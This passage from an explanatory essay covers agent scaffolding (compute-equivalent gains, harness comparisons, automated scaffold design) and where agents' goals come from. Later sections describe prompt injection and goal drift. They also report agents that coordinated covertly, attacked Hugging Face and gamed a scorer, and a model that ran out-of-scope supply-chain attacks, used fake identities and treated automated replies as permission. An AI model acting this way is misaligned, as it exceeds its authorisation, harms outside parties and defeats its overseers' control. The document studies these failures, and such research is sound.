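3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 4 points to a model's score on a coding test, and that a scaffold adds 6. The scaffold then adds as much as 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 tenfold increases, so its compute-equivalent gain is 10¹·⁵, or about 32.

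Small errors in either improvement can change the estimate greatly because the ratio of the two is an exponent. If tenfold compute added 3 points instead of 4, the same scaffold would match the gain from 10², or 100, times the compute.

The measure becomes misleading near a benchmark's maximum score. A model that already scores 97 out of 100 might gain only half a point from ten times the compute. A scaffold that adds 2 points by correcting the format of its answers would then have a gain of 10,000, although the model is hardly more useful.

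It also fails when a bare model cannot do the task at all. Training can't teach a model what a shop is charging for a hairbrush today, so a model without web access never matches the score of one that can look up the price, and *C′* doesn't exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents, including one that carried out chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment. If a model can't write a working program under any conditions, though, a record of its failed attempts may add nothing, in which case the gain is 1.

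### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from both scaffolds and further training using results in other papers, and ran no experiments of their own. The table shows some of their estimates, with the cost of running the enhanced model as a multiple of the original cost.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to call simple tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 1× |
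| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on several tests | 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80× |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 200× |
| Tree of Thoughts | Not enough data | About 100× |
| InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 1× |

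Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical benefit. Their estimates for LATS show how rough the method is. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, and GPT-4 had used perhaps ten times as much training compute, so the gain was above 10. On a different test, they estimated a gain of about 400 from a trend line through only two data points.

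InstructGPT has the largest figure in the table and no scaffold, so the survey is at least as much evidence for cheap additional training as for scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models, an early sign that these gains might not last.

### How training took over tool use

The main objection to the substitution argument is that training absorbs what scaffolds once supplied. Tool use is a good example.

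HuggingGPT, a project from spring 2023, let ChatGPT call other AI models from Hugging Face, an online library, for tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. The code put descriptions of the available tools in the prompt and asked the model to choose one. In a separate step, it showed the model examples of correctly written calls to that tool. Herd noted that one to forty examples were enough, although calls still failed fairly often. He valued the method's simplicity because an agent could in principle find a new tool on the web, read its description and start using it.

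Other researchers were already training models to use tools. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. Toolformer learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools through additional training that used about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. It outscored GPT-3, which took about twenty times as much compute to train, on factual, mathematical and date questions. Its translations didn't improve significantly, even though it could call a translation system.

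Developers now routinely train models to use tools, so a prompt seldom has to teach the basic skill. It still has to list the available tools, and code still has to run them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured how much the list and the code help in machine learning engineering, where an agent has to build a system that makes predictions from data.

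In one condition, the model received a description of the task and the data and wrote a complete program as text. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and could try again. In the other condition, the same model could open files, run commands and debug its program as it worked. The model had six hours in both conditions. Direct access to files and commands produced the largest improvement in the study, and even a weaker model benefited. The final versions of DeepSeek V4 gained more from this access than the preview versions had, which Brilliantov and colleagues take as a sign that skill with tools matters more than model size.

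Training has thus made HuggingGPT's worked examples largely unnecessary, but it seems to have made the connection to the tools more valuable.

### How training took over deliberation

Tree of Thoughts dates from when models needed a scaffold to organise their deliberation. In one of its test puzzles, the model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, to make 24. The code prompts the model for possible first steps, then prompts it several times to rate how promising each one is. It expands the best candidates and drops the rest until it reaches a solution such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The program visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this used over 100 times as much compute as writing one chain of thought.

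A reasoning model can do this kind of searching within its own chain of thought. It can also reason only briefly on an easy puzzle, whereas Tree of Thoughts follows its search procedure however easy the puzzle is. The search still takes computation, but the user now pays for a long chain of thought instead of many short calls.

Brilliantov and colleagues found the same change in longer tasks. They gave an agent 24 hours and compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution to improve next: always the latest, always the best, a balance between good and little-explored solutions, or a fresh start each time. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points against human competitors, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so none was clearly better. They then removed the rules and let the model work in one continuous session, with a short prompt to carry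 on whenever it stopped. This version, called Malena, won medals more often than any of the four. In the recorded runs, it tried unusual techniques, reused its own code and concentrated on improving performance towards the end, without a program to schedule these steps.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) seems to contradict this. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models with a simple ReAct loop, with a scaffold that wrote a plan before acting, and with one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points on the harder questions, and the planning scaffolds did better than ReAct, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

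However, Starace switched off reasoning for every model to control costs. The planning calls may have replaced reasoning that Opus would normally do itself, in which case the experiment shows how much scaffolding helped before models were trained to do that reasoning. The scaffolds also had somewhat different tools, and the 28-point gap excludes runs ruined by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only about 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

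### What training cannot absorb

Defenders of scaffolding can reply that some functions have to stay outside a single model call, however good the model becomes. Fan and Lan list several that the software around a model now handles, including lasting state, tool execution, scheduling and recovery from failures.

Three cases from the hairbrush agent show why. First, the customer bought a natural-bristle brush last month, after the developer finished training the model, so only a stored record can give the agent this fact. Second, the customer allows the agent to spend fifteen dollars. Training can make the model likely to respect that limit, but only a check in the payment code can guarantee that a sixteen-dollar order fails. Third, if the computer crashes just after the agent pays, the agent needs a log of the payment when it restarts, or it may buy the brush again.

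This reply shows that agents will still need scaffolds. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds can replace better models, because a larger model needs the purchase history, the spending limit and the payment log just as much as a smaller one. These parts let a model apply its ability to a long task with real consequences, but they add little to its ability to write a difficult program or a proof.

### Comparing scaffolds on software tasks

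Scaffolds and models often change together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. The best evidence comes from studies that use the same model throughout. Starace cites a 2025 report by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, with little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% with much more. Later studies mostly compare one competent scaffold with another and find smaller differences.

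METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, usually tests models in two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe makes extra model calls before every action, one to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions, and several more to rate them. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

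METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code probably wasn't limited by its token budget, because quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

Some failures in the logs are consistent with the products being designed for conversation. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that better prompts might have helped moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have made better use of it.

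*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that much of the recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It also claims that METR doesn't test models in these products, but a reply in the comments corrects this. The broader claim could still be true, because METR measured only what an agent can do alone. A product that lets a programmer see each change and redirect the agent may save hours of work without improving that.

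Models may also do better in the scaffolds their developers build. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to improve other language models through training. The open-source scaffold OpenCode matched a developer's own scaffold only with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.3% in OpenCode and 17.1% in Claude Code. However, most configurations had just one run.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a scaffold gets better as its developers keep working on it. The study tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, all with the same Qwen model. Each release attempted each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

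The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest did best. The correlation between release order and success was weak and not statistically significant (ρ = 0.21, *p* = 0.23). The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of over 70%. With only 100 runs per release, the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected one proportional to the increase in tokens.

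Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much scaffolding a strong model needs. Their main test was MLE-bench, a set of old machine learning competitions in which an agent can win a medal by scoring as well as the best human entrants. They started from Malena's single session with the open model GLM 5.2 and added features that other systems use. The table gives results on 14 tasks.

| Version of the agent | Tasks with a medal |
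|---|---|
| Single session | 55.7% |
| Can delegate work to helper agents | 45.2% |
| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 33.3% |

No addition improved the result, and messages between agents made it clearly worse. Part of that loss came from agents submitting the wrong entry. They would have won medals in 53.0% of tasks if they had always submitted the one with the best hidden score.

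On a larger set of 30 tasks, Malena with GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best specialised system tested. With other leading models, Malena either did better than the specialised systems or did not differ significantly from them. The one partial exception was Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, with which the specialised system MLEvolve had the higher average. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that weaker models still benefit from a workflow designed for them, and that training for agentic work removes this benefit. They acknowledge that they may have tuned Malena and the other systems unequally, and they tried to reduce any imbalance by fixing faults in the other systems and testing different settings.

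These null results concern extra layers added to an agent that already works. Malena already has a scaffold with access to files and commands, a tool for registering entries, and tools for running jobs in the background. Outside software engineering, specialised scaffolding can still help a strong model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that it kept a lead of about seven points on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, at a higher cost.

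### Scaffolds that agents design

If hand-designed layers add little, an automated search might find better ones. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system in which a coding agent writes scaffolds for another model, whose weights stay fixed:

1. The coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through a folder with the code, scores and full logs of all earlier scaffolds.
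2. It works out why they failed and writes a new scaffold.
3. The system tests the new scaffold on a set of practice tasks.
4. It saves the code, score and logs in the folder, and the cycle repeats.

A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The coding agent found better scaffolds when it could read the full logs. In a text classification experiment, its best scaffold reached 56.7% accuracy during the search with the full logs, 41.3% with only code and scores, and 38.7% with code, scores and summaries written by a model.

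On the final classification tests, the winning scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the hand-designed playbook system ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. The gains were uneven, with accuracy rising from 29% to 45% in predicting criminal charges but falling from 16% to 14% in a chemistry task. In mathematics, a single scaffold raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a scaffold from Meta-Harness became the best for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on TerminalBench-2, a test of command-line work, with a score of 37.6%.

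Whether such gains can replace a larger model depends on what kind of improvement they are. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion*, distinguish between solving the same tasks more reliably and solving more of them. They ran each agent up to 128 times per task and calculated pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* runs of a task, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

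1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Averaging over all tasks gives pass@*k*.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves five of them and never solves the others, so it scores 50% however often it tries. Agent B solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. It scores 40% on average with one attempt per task, but nearly 80% with many attempts if one success per task is enough. Agent B can solve more of the tasks, but less reliably.

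Kim and colleagues used the Meta-Harness method to improve scaffolds for small models, then compared these models with larger ones in the original scaffolds. In predicting criminal charges, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B with its new scaffold beat the 120-billion-parameter version by 16 percentage points on a single attempt. With 11 attempts the larger model was ahead, and with 64 it solved 60% of the cases, compared with 56% for the smaller one. The new scaffold mainly helped the small model solve more often the cases it could already solve. Within 64 attempts, the small model solved 53 cases with the original scaffold, and with the new one it solved 49 of those and seven others.

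The scaffold did help an agent solve more problems when it led the agent to new information. One HotpotQA question required the name of the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold restated the question in its second search and never found the relevant article in 128 runs. The new scaffold instead searched for the name it had found in its first search. It found the article in 125 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

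The advantage was smaller on difficult problems. On HotpotQA's hard questions, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts with the original scaffold and at most 73.2% with the new ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.0%. Directing the search towards hard questions raised the smaller model's first-attempt score to 59.3%, close to the larger model's 59.5%, but its total after 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would make the final gap two questions. The result is suggestive but can't support a firm conclusion about the limits of scaffolding.

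A better scaffold can therefore match a model several times larger for someone who needs one good answer to an ordinary question, but only on the kind of task the scaffold was made for. When Kim and colleagues applied the classification scaffold to three new subjects, it solved fewer cases in each over 64 attempts than the original scaffold did. The search had produced a rule that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. That rule allowed several labels per case, which is right for criminal charges but wrong for bank customers' requests, which have one label each.

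The scaffolds also depend on the model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, different models made completely different changes to the same initial scaffold. *HarnessX* (2026) found that automated changes improved results on SWE-bench Verified mainly by rewriting the prompt, and only for models capable enough to follow the new instructions. A gain with one model may therefore shrink or disappear with the next, and the search for a good scaffold has to be run again.

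### What the extra calls cost

Writing a scaffold is cheap compared with training a model, but its users pay for the extra calls on every task. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At that price, ten times the compute would cost an additional $450 million. Suppose a task costs one cent with a single call, and a scaffold like LATS makes it 80 times as expensive. The scaffold then adds 79 cents per task and remains cheaper than the larger model for about the first 570 million tasks.

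A small company with a thousand tasks a day would need over 1,500 years to reach that number, so it should choose the scaffold. A provider handling a hundred million tasks a day would reach it in six days. If further training could teach the model the same skill at 1% of the original cost, it would pay for itself after about 630,000 tasks. The example ignores the higher running cost of a larger model or a longer chain of thought, but it shows that large providers have a strong reason to train useful scaffold functions into their models.

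The agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested used more tokens on tasks they failed to solve (about 698,000 on average) than on tasks they solved (about 259,000), probably because they kept editing and testing without getting closer to a solution. Small additions to a scaffold also compound. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, so a longer opening prompt or an extra step adds tokens to every later call. In the latest releases, the opening prompt was about 8% longer and the agent made about 18% more calls.

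A simple scaffold can cost more in model calls than an elaborate one. Malena kept everything in one growing conversation, so its model calls cost about $12 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with $2 for AiScientist, a more elaborate system that starts fresh sessions. Renting the hardware for a 24-hour run cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

### Herd's forecast about small developers

Like Herd, Davidson and colleagues expected individuals and small companies to contribute to progress through scaffolds. This worried them because many more people would then be able to extend a model's capabilities, including in dangerous ways.

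Many small developers did take part. In April 2023, AutoGPT was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub. By February 2026, OpenCode had 454 contributors and more GitHub followers than either Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. METR's result also supports Herd on one point, because it shows that a small organisation with a simple loop can match the largest AI companies' products, at least on autonomous tasks.

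But the same result suggests that a scaffold gives its developer little lasting advantage. The companies that make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also train the models, so they can adapt the model and the scaffold to each other. Small developers spread agents quickly and tried many designs, but the companies later made some of these designs unnecessary through training. On the software tasks studied here, most of the further improvement came from the models.

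Automated design further lowers the cost of building scaffolds, and academic groups have led some of that work. But it also makes these groups more dependent on the large companies. Lee et al. and Kim et al. both used one of Anthropic's strongest models to write their scaffolds.

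## Where a scaffolded agent's goals come from

An agent is more explicitly goal-directed than a chatbot because its goal is written down, and the agent restates it at each step, breaks it into subgoals and checks results against it. A chatbot's user can keep the goal in mind without stating it.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) states that a task's objective directs the agent's actions, determines which information is relevant and defines when the task is complete. The hairbrush agent has a fifteen-dollar limit, so the delivery charge is relevant and the price of combs is not. Its task ends when it has placed an order within the limit.

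An agent that serves the same person for months has no single objective of this kind. Dou and colleagues propose that it should also create tasks for itself, such as updating an outdated preference or preparing for a need it expects to recur. The agent would then write some of its goals itself, including some that nobody asked for.

### Written goals and effective goals

An agent may not act in ways that serve the goal written in its prompt. Its effective goal, the outcome that best explains what it does across many situations, can therefore differ from the written one.

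A successful result seldom shows which goal an agent was pursuing. Suppose a shopping agent buys the cheapest suitable hairbrush ten times in a row, and the shop always lists the cheapest brush first. The agent may be looking for the lowest price, or it may be taking the first acceptable brush to finish sooner. To find out, someone would have to move the cheapest brush down the list, and the answer would still be an inference from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations.

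### Seven sources and a conflict between two of them

Herd's *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* lists sources from both training and operation. The examples here apply them to the hairbrush agent.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Training on human writing | A preference for well-known brands, as in much writing about shopping |
| Further training | A tendency to finish tasks, because finished tasks earned reward |
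| The developer's instructions | Use only the customer's existing account |
| The user's request | Buy a natural-bristle brush for under fifteen dollars |
| Prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text the agent reads | A product page tells AI assistants to add a gift set |
| Chain of thought | A subgoal of finding a discount |
| Continual learning | A new belief about which materials count as natural |

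The last source includes stored memories, which can change how an agent interprets its goal long after release. Ordinary text, such as a customer's complaint or a message from another agent, can also influence an agent without anyone planning an attack.

Now suppose the only natural-bristle brush costs sixteen dollars with delivery, and the shop gives new customers two dollars off. The agent adopts the subgoal of getting the total below fifteen dollars and finds that it could open a second account in the customer's name. If it follows the developer's instruction against this, it reports that no brush meets the request. If its trained tendency to finish tasks prevails, it opens the account and pays fourteen dollars. A checker that compares only the bristles and the price with the user's request would score the second outcome higher, even though the developer's instruction was in the prompt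 throughout.

Herd wants the developer's instructions to remain dominant. He has some hope because models mostly do what prompts tell them, and he expects developers to work hard on the problem because stray goals make products unreliable. He suggests training agents to detect and reject unwanted goals that enter their chain of thought, or improving their general ability to reason about which goals to accept. One reader replied that looking for goals in the chain of thought often doesn't work, because the model does much of the work implicitly. If so, an agent trained to reject unwanted goals in its chain of thought could still act on one that it never wrote down.

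Agents can also confuse the sources of their goals in ordinary use. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra handles such messages better.

### A fund manager under pressure

Researchers can test which goal an agent serves by putting it in a situation where two goals require different actions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The two goals required buying different shares, so the agent's trades showed which one it was serving.

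In the first experiment, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while messages pushed it towards the other goal. News articles described the fund's struggles or its competitors' success, investors and employees sent critical emails, and unrelated technical questions distracted the agent. Once it had begun to drift, it received news articles praising its strategy. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

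Arike and colleagues measured goal drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = baseline share − share under pressure

Each share is the fraction of the available money that the agent invested in line with its written goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score would be 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and an increase in the share counts as 0.

They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random variations of each condition. When the prompt only told the agent to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to minimise emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt also told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one.

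The effect of this added wording suggests that some of the measured drift came from how the agent interpreted its instructions. A human fund manager told simply to maximise profit might reasonably respond to investors who object to pollution, since a fund that loses its investors makes no profit. The short prompt did not specify how the agent should treat such objections.

The experiment also showed that a model's training and the messages it receives can together shape its goals. Messages were more effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, than when they bluntly demanded a change. An email about pensioners who depended on the fund's returns could therefore lead the model away from its instructions by appealing to values it learned in training.

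### When a temporary goal becomes permanent

In a second experiment, the agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. It then had to notice when the fund had reached a set target and switch back to its main goal. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the profit phase and measured drift over the ten quarters that followed.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed its main goal closely after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. It showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell high-emission shares it already held. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

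The length of the history alone explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was usually much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift rose as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an agent's own past actions become a source of goals even when nobody intended them as instructions.

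Arike and colleagues warn that their environment was too simple to measure drift reliably in stronger models and advise against using it to compare future models.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models all date from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication with models released in 2026.

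With a more explicit prompt, they found almost no drift in the newer models over 30 quarters of pressure. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the written goal. A capable model may therefore drift from its written goal if its scaffold gives it a weaker model's history to continue.

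Prompt wording again affected the result, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. With the vaguer prompt, models often endorsed the assigned goal in their messages but still held portfolios that departed from it.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, without announcing the change in a message. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Editing a written goal may therefore fail to redirect an agent that has a long history of pursuing a different one.

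The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, but it faced pressure in messages to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Low drift isn't the same as good behaviour, since many people would prefer an agent that departed from this goal.

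A model's values can make its goals more likely to drift in one direction than in the other. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt and then pressured them to break it. The agents broke constraints more often when the constraints conflicted with the model's own values. The other main factors in the study were accumulated context and outside pressure.

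Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift also carries a risk, because an agent that holds firmly to a harmful goal could be harder to correct than one that is easily distracted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a particular piece of software, and OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company.

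Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They tried to get a passing score anyway, first alone and then together. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the automated scorer rather than stealing the answers. The written goal was to exploit the software in the specified way, but the effective goal seems to have been closer to getting the scorer to record a pass. An agent can often achieve both goals by solving the task, so the difference between them is easier to see when the task is impossible.

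Several of the goal sources Herd describes may have contributed. OpenAI supplied the task, and the agents generated subgoals in their chains of thought. Agents also sent each other assignments, and agents that accepted an assignment often delegated parts of it. Training may have made the agents persistent. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, but METR's findings don't establish how much training contributed.

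The agents' own scores don't fully explain their behaviour either. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the group. They may have had little to lose, because some already believed the scorer would disqualify them.

Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined it anyway. They kept pursuing a passing score but disregarded the limits on how to get it, which is different from the drift seen in the investment experiments. A test that checks only whether an agent remembers its goal would miss this failure.

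A comment on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, points out that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join in.

The investigation had limits. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

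### Two tests with opposite rankings

In September 2026, two organisations published tests of whether OpenAI's models stay within their authorised scope. OpenAI designed one in response to the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

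The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Astra before its public release and got a less reassuring result. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block such activity.

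| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Going beyond the authorised target | Completing a supply-chain attack outside the scope |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| Safeguards | No production safeguards for Sol | Cyber classifiers off |
| Tester | The model's developer | A government institute |

The tests count different things. An agent could fail OpenAI's test with a single step beyond its target, while AISI's figure covers only complete attacks, which require many successful steps. AISI's percentages therefore depend on ability as well as willingness:

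rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

If both models attempted an attack in half of the runs, success rates of about 58% for Astra and 13% for Sol would produce AISI's figures. These rates are hypothetical, but Astra is clearly the more capable attacker. In a later AISI test of hacking ability, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Breaking in was the models' assigned goal, so the test doesn't show whether they would stay within a narrower one.

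Ability may not be the whole explanation. AISI also found that Astra engaged more often than the older models in other unsanctioned activities, such as using fake identities to deceive software developers.

The agents also started from different situations. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and Astra then proposed the unauthorised attack. Such a summary shows the agent that the permitted routes have not worked, which may make it more likely to try a forbidden one. МирТесен's *GPT-6 Astra сильнее других моделей OpenAI склонна к несанкционированным действиям*, a brief item on a Russian media platform, adds that AISI used Petri, a tool in which a second language model simulates the scenario.

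Unclear instructions can't explain all of the attacks. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

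### How far each result generalises

The same model can attempt to cheat at very different rates in different tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. After an incident during its own testing in July, AISI also reviewed 122 runs and found out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Only one of these was among Sol's 35 runs, and the other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agents in those tests had live internet access. OpenAI notes that the prompt named some systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

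Sol's rates of 48%, 12.6%, 6.3% and about 3% therefore describe its behaviour under particular conditions, and none is a general probability that it will exceed its authority.

OpenAI's result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because OpenAI already knew which failure it wanted to prevent. OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards. A result of 0% doesn't rule out rare failures. With 100 independent runs, for example, a true violation rate of 3% would produce no violations about 5% of the time.

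OpenAI also has broader evidence of improvement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, its technical safety report, that models' awareness of being tested limits what such evaluations can show.

Improvement in OpenAI's tests did not prevent serious violations in AISI's test. AISI's result doesn't show how often the released product would attempt such an attack, since OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. The two tests would be easier to compare if each reported attempts separately from completed violations, with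 the same safeguards for both models.

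## Aligning an agent by stating its goals in language

Natural language alignment means giving an agent its goals in ordinary language and having it reason about them in language before it acts. Herd, who credits the approach to David Shapiro's 2021 book, applied it to the agents of 2023 and advised people running AutoGPT to include harm reduction among the goals they typed in. The case for the method has four premises:

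1. The model understands goals stated in ordinary language.
2. The scaffold keeps those goals in view throughout the task.
3. The agent's deliberation about the goals governs what it does.
4. The method costs developers little, because useful agents need most of it anyway.

The first premise has held up well. Herd observed in 2023 that GPT-4 weighed ethical goals against practical ones much as a well-informed person would. The second is mostly an engineering problem, since code can repeat the goals in every prompt. The third is the most doubtful, because a model can understand a goal, have it in its prompt and still do something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

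### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents make humanity much less likely to lose control of advanced AI. They compared these agents with systems that learn their goals from a mathematical reward, which have three weaknesses.

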